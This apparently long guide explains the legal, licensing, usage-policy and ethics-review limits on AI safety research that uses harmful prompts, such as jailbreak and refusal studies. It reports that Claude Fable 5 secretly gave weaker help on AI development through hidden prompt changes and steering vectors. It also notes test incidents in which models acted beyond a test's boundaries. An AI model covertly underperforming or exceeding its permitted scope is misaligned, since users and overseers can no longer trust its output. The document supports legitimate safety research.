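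The official text of 25 August 2026 shows section 72 as not yet in force. Powell's *MOJ circular* lists the offences that a Ministry of Justice notice announced as newly in force in November, and the image-generator offence is not among them. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), however, reported in October that the government had already made it illegal to adapt a model to generate such images. Parliament had passed the offence, but ministers had apparently still not brought it into force by late 2026. The older offences covering the images themselves applied throughout.

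### How the technology testing defence works

Section 111, in Part 5 of the same Act, offers a way to test models without committing these offences. It does not itself protect anyone. It gives a government minister, the Secretary of State, the power to create a defence, which would work as follows:

1. The minister drafts regulations, after consulting the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on matters within their devolved powers.
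2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The minister authorises particular people or organisations to test. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations.
4. The authorised tester works under conditions, which may appear in the regulations or come directly from the minister. The minister may also charge fees to recover the costs of the scheme.
5. If a tester breaks the conditions, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may also make a breach a criminal offence, punishable only by a fine.

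The Act refers simply to "persons", so a university could in principle apply. In its announcement, the UK government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that ministers could authorise staff in government departments. Neither document mentions universities.

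The purpose of the test must be to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology can be used to create it. This clearly covers a study of whether a model will produce abuse images. It may not cover a study of how refusals work inside the model, although the defence can extend to activities "in connection with" a test. A team studying refusals would need an authorisation that describes its actual work.

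Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover. For England and Wales, these include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing an image-generator, creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing extreme pornography. The list also includes section 69 on written advice about abuse, which makes the defence relevant to language models. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government widened an earlier version of the power partly to cover advice on grooming.

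The list in section 112 does not include the offence in section 99 of the Act, which prohibits making or supplying generators of fake intimate images. That offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. A researcher who adapts an image model to generate such images would need one of the offence's own defences, such as proof of having taken all reasonable steps to prevent the model's use on people without their consent. Ministers can add offences to the list through further regulations.

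The conditions for testing are also still undecided. A minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government planned to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design these safeguards, including ways to prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing.

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but this only gave ministers the power to make regulations. By late 2026 there was no public sign that they had made any or authorised a tester. A team should therefore treat the defence as unavailable until it has written authorisation.

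### Whether testing should be compulsory

The government argues that developers need the defence so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their models. If nobody may ask a model for abuse material, a developer cannot check whether the model's safeguards work or whether a change to the model has broken them, and the first clear evidence of a failure may come from offenders.

The case rests partly on the growth of the problem, though the figures are mixed. The government's announcement led with IWF data showing that reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025. Each report is a web page that may hold many images. Individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560 over the same period, although the number in the most severe category rose. More recent figures show a clearer increase. According to the Free Press Journal,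 the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

These figures show why prevention matters, but not how much testing would achieve. Offenders often fine-tune an ordinary open-weight model on abuse images, and a developer's tests of the original model may not reveal how easy this is. Testing is likely to help most with hosted services, where the developer can still repair the safeguards.

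Child-protection campaigners welcomed the defence but wanted testing to be mandatory. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said that testing "cannot be optional" and called for a legal duty on AI developers to use the new provision (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, 2025). The public seems to agree. In a poll reported in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026), 78% of UK adults said that companies should have to test for harms before releasing a product.

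The campaigners have a good point, because a developer that expects bad results has little reason to test voluntarily. But the defence would have to be in place before a duty to test, since the government could hardly order companies to do something that exposes them to prosecution. The duty would also do little for independent researchers, who would still need their own authorisation.

### US federal law

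American law has no equivalent of the UK's testing defence. Section 2252A of Title 18 of the US Code prohibits possessing, receiving and distributing child sexual abuse images. The ban covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, and images altered to show an identifiable child. A defendant can sometimes avoid conviction by proving that no actual child was involved in making the image, but not if it shows an identifiable child. Section 1466A prohibits obscene images of children, including drawings, even if the child does not exist.

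Neither section has a defence for research or safety testing. Both have a narrow defence to possession for someone who holds fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and lets nobody else see them. This may help a researcher who comes across an image by accident, but it would not protect one who runs a planned experiment, which would probably produce more than two images and require keeping them for analysis.

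These sections cover images, not models, so they have no counterpart to the UK's image-generator offence. They also do not cover text alone, although American prosecutors have used general obscenity law against written stories about child abuse.

In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill that would encourage developers to look for abuse images in their training data. Screening training data is a different problem from testing what a finished model can generate. A bill also gives no protection until it becomes law, so an American team should ask its university's lawyers about the current law.

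Testers without legal protection can check separately whether an image model produces sexual images of adults and whether it produces ordinary images of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them. This evidence is only indirect, because a safeguard may block the combination, but no one has to request an illegal image.

### Terrorism, nuclear secrets, exports and personal data

The law on terrorist material is less restrictive for researchers. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 prohibits collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the Act has listed academic research as a reasonable excuse. Once a researcher produces enough evidence of that purpose, the prosecution must disprove it. Bomb-making instructions generated by a model could fall under section 58, so the team should record why it needs such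 material before generating any. The excuse covers holding the material, but publishing it can be a separate offence.

US law on nuclear weapons has no comparable allowance. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing or making these weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies regardless of who wrote the information, so in principle it could include a correct design that a model pieced together from public sources. Researchers without a security clearance should not test whether a model can produce such a design. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff can lawfully judge the answers.

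Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. Published information is generally exempt, and so are the results of fundamental research that the team intends to publish. If a model produces detailed instructions for a controlled technology and the team withholds them for safety reasons, the exemption may no longer apply. A team with international members should settle whether export controls apply before it generates completions on chemical, biological or military subjects.

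The law usually allows researchers to use prompts that contain personal data, but only under certain conditions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart require a legal basis even for storing information about an identifiable person. Posts about suicide need extra protection because they reveal something about the writer's health. Both laws relax some duties for scientific research, including limits on reusing data for a new purpose, provided researchers adopt safeguards such as removing names and keeping only the data they need.

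### What the example team must leave out

The example team should choose its harmful prompts from each benchmark's documentation and category labels, because filtering a file after downloading it is too late. BeaverTails has a child abuse category, and some of its answers might count as advice about abuse. If the team cannot download a benchmark without such a category, it should ask the maintainers for a filtered copy or use another source.

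| Material in a benchmark | What to do before downloading | Does recording only activations help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, real or generated | Leave out the whole file | No, because downloading an image is already an offence |
| Sexual text about children, or requests for help to abuse them | Leave out the category, with any paired answers | Only by avoiding new completions |
| Requests for help with terrorism | Keep if the study needs them, and record the reason | Yes, because the model writes no instructions |
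| Extracts from terrorist manuals | Leave out unless the study depends on them | No, because the extract is itself the risky material |
| General questions about nuclear weapons | Keep if they contain no technical detail that is not already public | Yes, because the model writes no design |
| Posts by identifiable people | Leave out, or establish a legal basis first | No, because activations can reveal the post |

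Leaving out every request about child abuse goes further than the law requires. A request for advice contains no advice itself, and a team with a good reason to study such requests might be able to hold them lawfully. The example team has no such reason, since it can compare harmful and harmless prompts using fraud, weapons and harassment. It should say in the paper that it left these requests out, because its probe may not recognise them.

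If the team finds an illegal image despite these checks, it should stop work, avoid making copies and call the university's lawyers, who can arrange a report to the police or the IWF. Nobody should email the image to a colleague for a second opinion, since that could count as distributing it.

Recording only activations removes the risk that the model will write something the team cannot legally possess, but it does not make an unlawful prompt or image lawful. The Protection of Children Act also treats stored data that can be converted into an indecent photograph as a photograph. If a model takes images as input and someone could reconstruct the original image from its activations, the saved activations might meet that definition, although this argument seems untested in court.

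An activation-only design also will not protect a team from the image-generator offence once it comes into force, because possessing the model is enough even if nobody runs it. This is unlikely to affect the example team, which uses an unaltered text model. A team that downloads "uncensored" image models from public websites should check what each one was trained to produce, since a description that mentions children would give the team cause to suspect an illegal generator.

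## Permission from the companies that supply models

Material that is legal to hold can still come with contractual limits. The example team needs a licence to run its model locally, and accepts a second contract if it sends text to a commercial service such as Claude or ChatGPT. To study a closed model's internals, it would need a special agreement with the company, which few outsiders have.

### Licences for downloadable models

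Some open-weight licences put almost no limits on use. Apache 2.0, written for ordinary software, lets people run, alter and share a model for any purpose, as long as they pass on the licence, keep its notices and mark the files they have changed. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 under this licence. It also asks users to follow its responsible-use guidelines, but Apache 2.0 does not require this. A team can therefore run harmful prompts through Olmo 3, generate answers or train away its refusals without breaking the licence.

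Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, the model that Khatri and colleagues used, is stricter. Its acceptable use policy prohibits using the model to generate or further unlawful activity or content, including terrorism, child exploitation and malicious code, and has no exception for research. A study that only records activations easily fits within this policy, because the model writes nothing. Generating bomb-making instructions to see whether the model will comply is harder to reconcile with the wording, even if nobody means to use the instructions. Safety researchers often publish such experiments on Llama, and Meta does not seem to have taken any of them to court. But Meta could stop tolerating these experiments, so a team that wants certainty should ask the company or pick another model.

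The policies for Llama 3.2 and later versions also prohibit deliberately removing safety measures. A team that trains away a model's refusals would probably breach this rule, whatever it does with the checkpoint afterwards.

Google's terms for Gemma 3 are stricter again. They prohibit attempts to get round safety filters or to intentionally make the model act against Google's prohibited use policy, which is what a jailbreak study does. The policy makes an exception for scientific work, but only in its rule on sexual content. Google later released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which has very different terms, so a team should read the licence of the exact version it downloads.

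Licences also affect what a team can release. Anyone who uses Llama 3.1 or its outputs to train another AI model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". This rule arguably covers a probe trained on Llama's activations, and it is easy to follow. Anyone who shares an altered Gemma 3 checkpoint must bind the recipients to Google's use restrictions. This requirement probably doesn't apply to a probe, because Google's definition of a derivative covers models built to perform similarly to Gemma, and a probe only sorts prompts into groups.

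Researchers usually accept these terms by clicking a button on a download page. A student may not have the authority to accept them on a university's behalf, so the team should first find out who does.

### Usage policies and account bans

A hosted model comes with broader restrictions, which the company can enforce directly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits text to its models, including customers who use them through another company's cloud. It prohibits intentionally bypassing the models' safeguards without prior authorisation, for example by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs".

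If the example team wanted to send its 1,000 harmful prompts to Claude and count the refusals, it should ask Anthropic first, because the policy's wording is broad enough to cover the experiment. The team could still argue that a plainly worded request bypasses nothing, since Claude is free to refuse. The policy allows security research on systems that researchers own or have permission to test, but this exception concerns breaking into computer systems and does not extend to Claude's own safeguards. Anthropic also prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. This might seem to rule out abusive prompts, although researchers with a clear purpose could argue that their prompts were not needless.

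Anthropic's systems may automatically block an individual answer. Anthropic says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. If the company suspects a violation, it can warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account.

Losing an account can disrupt a whole laboratory. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through another account and prohibits others from giving them access. If a banned student finished an experiment on a login lent by a colleague, both would breach the policy.

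### Sending harmful text to a commercial model for grading

Many teams generate completions on their own machines, then use a stronger commercial model to judge whether each one is harmful. They ask that model only for a verdict, not for harmful output, but they still send harmful text to a live service and so lose one of the main advantages of working locally.

The text being graded can also trigger safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that automated checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A completion about malware could therefore cause a block even though the researcher asked only for a yes or no.

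Such blocks can bias the results. Suppose the example team generates 200 completions and 90 are harmful, a rate of 45%. If the grader blocks 30 of the harmful ones and none of the rest, the team receives 170 verdicts, 60 of them "harmful", and reports a rate of about 35%. The blocked completions are also likely to be the most dangerous ones, which the team most needs to count.

In the Claude apps, a blocked request goes by default to an Opus model, which writes the answer. The API uses this fallback only if the customer sets it up, and otherwise returns a response with a stop reason. A grading script needs to record every such response as missing. If fallback is on, the script also needs to note which model gave each verdict, because two models with different standards may have graded different parts of the data. The team may also have to pay for some blocked requests, because Anthropic charges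 for those that its biology, distillation and language-model development checks stop before any output. It does this to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

The team should plan how it will use the verdicts. Anthropic prohibits using outputs to train an AI model without prior authorisation. Reporting Claude's verdicts in a paper is not training, but using them as labels for a probe probably is. OpenAI's terms for business customers have allowed training classifiers on outputs, provided the customer does not distribute the classifiers. A team could lawfully build a probe under those terms and then find that it could not publish it.

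A locally run grader avoids most of these problems. HarmBench includes one. It may be less accurate than the best commercial models, but no outside company sees the text or blocks part of it, and the grader will not change during the study.

### Verification programmes for cybersecurity

AI companies have a practical reason to relax safeguards for some users. The maintainer of a piece of code and a thief may use identical words to ask a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that blocking such requests hinders honest work, and in February 2026 it launched a pilot that checks who is asking. The pilot has since become part of Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme that OpenAI launched in May. The company added two access tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*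 (2026).

Anthropic offers three tiers in its *Cyber Verification Program*. More than one covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find weaknesses, with its owner's permission.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Defensive work only |
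| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs | Generally no relaxed safeguards on the strongest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, controlled vulnerability research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

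A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but only an owner or administrator of the university's account can submit the application. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access by showing government identification and, if asked, taking a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team reviews have been running late. Anthropic and the US government together examine every application for Specialized Access.

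The security conditions become stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also provide evidence, such as a security certificate for the organisation and a redacted test report. Few university groups that study language models could meet all these requirements.

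OpenAI asks individuals for a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key. Before approval has any effect, an administrator must enable Daybreak for the right users or projects, and on newer models the user must then select it before making a request. This is a sensible precaution because the usual safeguards stay in place when a researcher is doing ordinary work.

Both companies restrict the programmes to authorised work, and neither lets a member simply pass access on to clients, though Anthropic can separately approve a service for customers. Anthropic stores users' data by default to look for misuse, and its staff may review exchanges that automated systems flag. Some organisations already have an exemption from this storage and can keep it. OpenAI handles data storage separately, so approval for Daybreak does not include an exemption. A team with confidential prompts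 should settle how its data will be stored before it applies.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a verified user's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in the Claude developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. An individual who turns off the required account security can lose Daybreak approval. Turning it back on does not restore the approval, so the user has to verify their identity again and may still be turned down. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

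### Programmes for biology

Access for biologists has developed more slowly. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, the model still passed many questions about viruses, poisons and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and promised a way for verified scientists to get access. It was then working with the US government on a programme for its more capable Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the programme as established and said wider enrolment would follow soon.

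Researchers can now apply for access to the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company describes the users as vetted organisations and stores their data for 30 days by default. It has published much less about who is eligible and when access can be withdrawn than it has for cybersecurity, so applicants will have to ask about both.

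OpenAI limits its equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. It considers their biosafety and security controls, among other factors. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and have a biological research purpose that fits their institution's mission. A computer science department that wanted to study how a model answers questions about pathogens might struggle to meet that last condition.

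### The complaints of 2026

These schemes leave researchers dependent on a company's decisions, as two disputes in 2026 showed. In August, TechCrunch reported that researchers had lost their OpenAI access. On its troubleshooting page for Daybreak, OpenAI says it removed access from individual Blue accounts affected by a fault in its verification process. It apologised for what it called its own error and told those users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI gives no date for the removals, so they may not be the ones that TechCrunch reported. Either way, an honest user can lose access mid-project because of a company's mistake.

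The other dispute concerned AI research. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. In one paragraph, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with frontier language-model development, such as building the systems that train large models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adding steering vectors, which change a model's activations as it runs. Users would not see these interventions, whereas for cybersecurity and biology Fable openly passed the request to another model.

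Anthropic estimated that this limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break it. Secrecy may well make such a limit harder to evade, because someone who sees a refusal can reword the request, but it also misleads honest users. A researcher comparing Fable with another model could have published a poor score without knowing that Anthropic had lowered it.

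The policy drew fierce criticism, some of it from safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman (2026) collected several complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable was degrading its work on running models efficiently, according to The Next Web (2026).

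Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now pass visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. But Fortune (2026) reported that the company kept the restriction itself, citing national security and its ban on building competitors. Anthropic's October guidance for Fable 5 and 5.1 still listed a narrow set of blocked tasks, including distributed training systems and chip design.

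Making the blocks visible addresses the objection about deception, because researchers can now report them or use another model, but it doesn't address the objection about unequal access. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, proposed a programme that would give academics and nonprofit researchers Fable without these safeguards after checking their identity. Anthropic already does something similar in cybersecurity, where mistakes could do at least as much harm. However, a verified security team rarely competes with Anthropic, while an AI laboratory might.

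### Whether any programme covers alignment research

None of the four programmes covers alignment or interpretability research as such. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme leaves every other safeguard in place, and its life-sciences programme is for biologists. OpenAI's two programmes are split between the same two fields. A team studying how models respond to requests about fraud or harassment therefore has no programme to apply to.

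Relaxed safeguards help security teams whose work the model would otherwise refuse, but they often don't suit research on refusals. Teams studying refusals want to test the model with its ordinary safeguards, and want a promise that the company will not close their account for doing so. Anthropic's usage policy allows such testing with "prior authorization", but gives no criteria for granting it and no deadline for a reply.

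Free credits pay for a team's requests but do not give it permission to send any request it likes. Anthropic, for example, offers scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists with credits remained limited to Opus models.

### Outside access to closed models

Anyone who wants to examine a closed model's activations, or test a version without safeguards, must arrange more access with the company than an ordinary account provides.

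Governments received some of the earliest access under these schemes. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reported in April that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said in August that some outside evaluations use versions of models with lowered safeguards, to measure what a model can do without restrictions. It also said that two testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the test's intended boundaries. A company therefore has a safety reason to be selective about who receives such versions.

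Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its own employees. The company compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies deception and related behaviour in AI models, while Transluce and Goodfire build tools for examining what happens inside them. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, so an embedded assessor may not be able to examine everything.

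Both companies keep some influence over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report could reveal trade secrets or a working attack. But a company could also remove the evidence for a criticism and leave the criticism looking unsupported. Evaluators could guard against this by stating where a redaction falls and whether it affects their conclusions.

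These agreements give the public better evidence about closed models, but they do little for an ordinary university team. The companies chose the evaluators, and there is no general application process.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader solution in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They were concerned that usage policies written to stop abuse also deter people who look for flaws, because a researcher testing a model's safeguards may look exactly like someone trying to misuse it. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

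In the legal part of the proposal, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practice for reporting flaws. In the technical part, they would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to offer a fair way of getting them back. The second promise matters more in everyday research because AI companies have rarely sued academics, while an automated system can close an account in seconds.

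Several companies already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but some, including Anthropic and Meta, reserved sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected that this lets a company withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrass it. Even if no company ever did so, a cautious researcher might avoid questions whose answers could embarrass one.

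Companies have some reason to suspend accounts immediately, because criminals can call themselves researchers and a company that hosts a dangerous model cannot wait for a hearing while someone extracts a weapon design. But this does not justify making the company the only judge of whether the suspension was right. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Either would let a company act fast and still have someone else check the decision.

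In October 2024, the US government rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from the copyright law against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. Companies therefore still largely decide whether to permit such research.

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The safe harbour protects researchers only when they test the systems of an organisation that has adopted it.

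The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the original proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, under published criteria. They also agree not to retaliate against them through legal action or technical means such as closing accounts, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as leaving users' data alone and disclosing flaws responsibly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary and its protection is for evaluators taking part in this kind of testing, so it may not cover a team that sends jailbreaks from an ordinary account.

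The verification programmes adopted part of the 2024 proposal, since they vet people in advance and so automated systems block fewer honest users. But the companies do the vetting, and Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion, so the objection from 2024 applies to these programmes too.

### Permissions for the example study

The example team can avoid most of this by choosing its model carefully. Olmo 3 has the right dimensions, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets the team record activations, generate the 200 completions and later publish the probe without a verification programme or a letter from the Allen Institute. If the team prefers Llama 3.1 to compare its results with those of Khatri and colleagues, it can still record activations with little concern. It should ask Meta before generating completions on the most serious subjects, or leave those subjects out.

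The prompt datasets are licensed separately from the models. AdvBench and HarmBench use the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the user keeps the copyright notice. The BeaverTails licence permits only non-commercial use, which suits a university study but could cause problems if a company paid for the work or wanted to build the resulting probe into a product.

The team should grade the completions with its two annotators and a locally run classifier. If it needs a commercial grader, it should check the company's usage policy, count every blocked request and keep the verdicts out of the probe's training data unless it has permission to use them there.

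Before sending any harmful prompts to Claude or ChatGPT for comparison, the team should write to the company and describe the prompt categories, number of requests, account, dates and publication plans. The team should then wait for written authorisation that covers those details. A general reply welcoming safety research would not be enough, because it may never reach the staff or software that later reviews the account.

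The team should save a dated copy of every licence and policy it relies on. Companies revise these documents often, and the paper may appear a year after the experiment. If a reviewer asks whether the team had permission, the team can show the terms that applied when it ran the prompts.

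## Which ethics committee must review the study, and what it can judge

At an American university, the question of whether a study treats people properly goes to the institutional review board (IRB), even if the model's supplier has permitted the study. The IRB will often reply that research on harmful prompts is outside its authority. That answer depends on a few definitions, and a small change to the study can reverse it.

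### What an IRB reviews

An IRB protects research subjects by checking, before a study starts, that its plan follows the Belmont principles, including informed consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that an IRB can waive consent only if the research carries minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.

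Two definitions decide whether the Common Rule covers a study, and both appear in HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020). Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, which describes almost any study meant for publication. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher, whether professional or student, does either of the following:

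- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Interaction includes any communication between the researcher and the subject. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it, or gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect that it would not be made public. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out.

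The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) turns these definitions into a decision tree. The reviewer first asks whether the project is research and whether it involves human participants. If either answer is no, the project generally needs no IRB review. Otherwise, the reviewer considers what the AI system does in the study and what risks it brings, then chooses among exemption, expedited review and full-board review.

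| Outcome | When it applies | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not human-subjects research | The study obtains no information about a living person that meets the definition | Usually the IRB's office | Activations from public benchmark prompts |
| Exempt | There are human subjects, but the work fits a listed low-risk category | Usually the IRB's office, sometimes with a limited review by an IRB member | Published chat logs in which some users are identifiable |
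| Expedited review | The risk is minimal and the work fits a list of eligible procedures | One or more experienced IRB members | A study of how annotators react to mild insults |
| Full review | The risk is more than minimal, or the work does not qualify for a shorter route | The board, at a meeting | A study of how annotators react to detailed accounts of torture |

Minimal risk means the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. For most studies of harmful text, whether a board chooses expedited or full review depends on how it applies that phrase.

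Universities have been able to extend the Common Rule to research without federal funding by ticking a box on a form they file with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees IRBs. In June 2025, OHRP announced that it would remove the box. The Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) reports that OHRP had not followed through by January, having lost staff including its director. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) then announced changes to the form, partly to clarify which research the federal rules cover.

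A university can keep reviewing privately funded work under its own policy, so a team with a charity's grant needs to read that policy as well as the federal rules. Uncertainty about these requirements is normal. When OHRP reviewed the emails it received between 2020 and 2024, it found that people commonly asked when a study needs IRB approval.

### Why prompts and activations usually fall outside

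In the basic version of the example study, the team learns nothing about the people who wrote the prompts, so an IRB would almost certainly decide the study is not human-subjects research.

A study that obtains no information about people is not human-subjects research, even if the team generates 15,000 sets of weapons instructions. The definition does not depend on how dangerous the results are, so a decision that a study falls outside it is no evidence that the study is safe.

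Even when a study has human subjects, an IRB can't weigh every risk. Under section 46.111 of the Common Rule, it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge the research produces. If a team tested a new jailbreak and also surveyed its annotators, the IRB could judge the risk to the annotators but not the risk that criminals would use the published jailbreak. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) likewise describes IRBs as concerned more with direct effects on subjects than with what others later do with the results.

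### What brings a study into scope

The most common doubt is whether annotators count as human subjects. A researcher who pays someone to label completions interacts with that person and obtains information, but the information is about the completions, and the definition requires information about the individual. On that reading, an annotator who marks a text as harmful is not a subject of the study.

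Annotators become research subjects once the team studies them, for example by asking whether women and men judge threats differently, or whether people grow less sensitive after reading 100 violent answers. The annotators might do exactly the same work, but the team would now be drawing conclusions about them.

A study that uses real users' conversations with a chatbot can be in scope even if the team never contacts the users. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and many would expect this to stay private. The users are human subjects if the logs contain their names or details that would let the team readily identify them. The study may still be exempt if the logs are already publicly available, or if the team records the data without identifying details and does not try to trace anyone.

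Removing names may not be enough to prevent people from being identified. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators question the current definition of identifiability because AI makes re-identification easier. The agencies must re-examine the definition at least every four years. Until they change it, a team should tell the IRB if a search for the writers' exact words could identify them, and if the team plans to keep activations from which those words might be recovered.

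The definition also covers research that "generates" identifiable private information. A team does this if it gets a language model to output private facts about real people that the model memorised in training. A team planning to test for this should ask the IRB first, even if it never contacts those people and all its prompts are synthetic.

### The readers left out

A study can expose people to harmful text without having any human subjects. One example is *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), a replication of HateBench, which is a benchmark for hate speech detectors. The researchers asked nine language models for good, neutral and hateful statements about 34 groups of people and collected 16,524 answers. An automatic judge, GPT-5-mini, labelled 5,054 of them as hate speech.

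The researchers then checked the judge by labelling 900 randomly chosen answers by hand, 100 from each model. At the average lengths they report, that is about 75,000 words. If the sample matched the whole set, about 275 of those answers were hateful. The researchers also labelled 124 answers for which the judge had not returned a valid label, and found hate speech in 70 of them.

In their ethics appendix, Becker and colleagues say that all the data is synthetic and involves no human subjects or personal information, so the study is not human-subjects research. They add that they did all the checking themselves and exposed no outside annotators or crowdworkers to harmful content. They report no committee review in the appendix.

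This reasoning fits the American definition, and keeping the material away from crowdworkers did protect them. But the authors read it instead, and three of them have student email addresses at their institute in Potsdam. A student may find it harder than a hired annotator to refuse, particularly if a supervisor or a grade depends on the work. Nothing suggests that anyone was pressured or harmed here, but the usual wording, "no external annotators", does not account for team members who read the material.

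An IRB would probably not have counted the researchers as human subjects, since the study was not about them. Their protection depends on the university's duties to staff and students, and on the practical support the team arranges for anyone who reads the material.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no equivalent of the Common Rule for university research outside health and social care. Each university sets its own policy, partly to meet its funders' conditions, and committees can consider risks that an American IRB would leave out. Universities UK, which represents universities, advises them to use ethics approval to identify research on terrorist and extremist material. A study of bomb-making prompts could therefore need approval at a British university even if it has no human participants.

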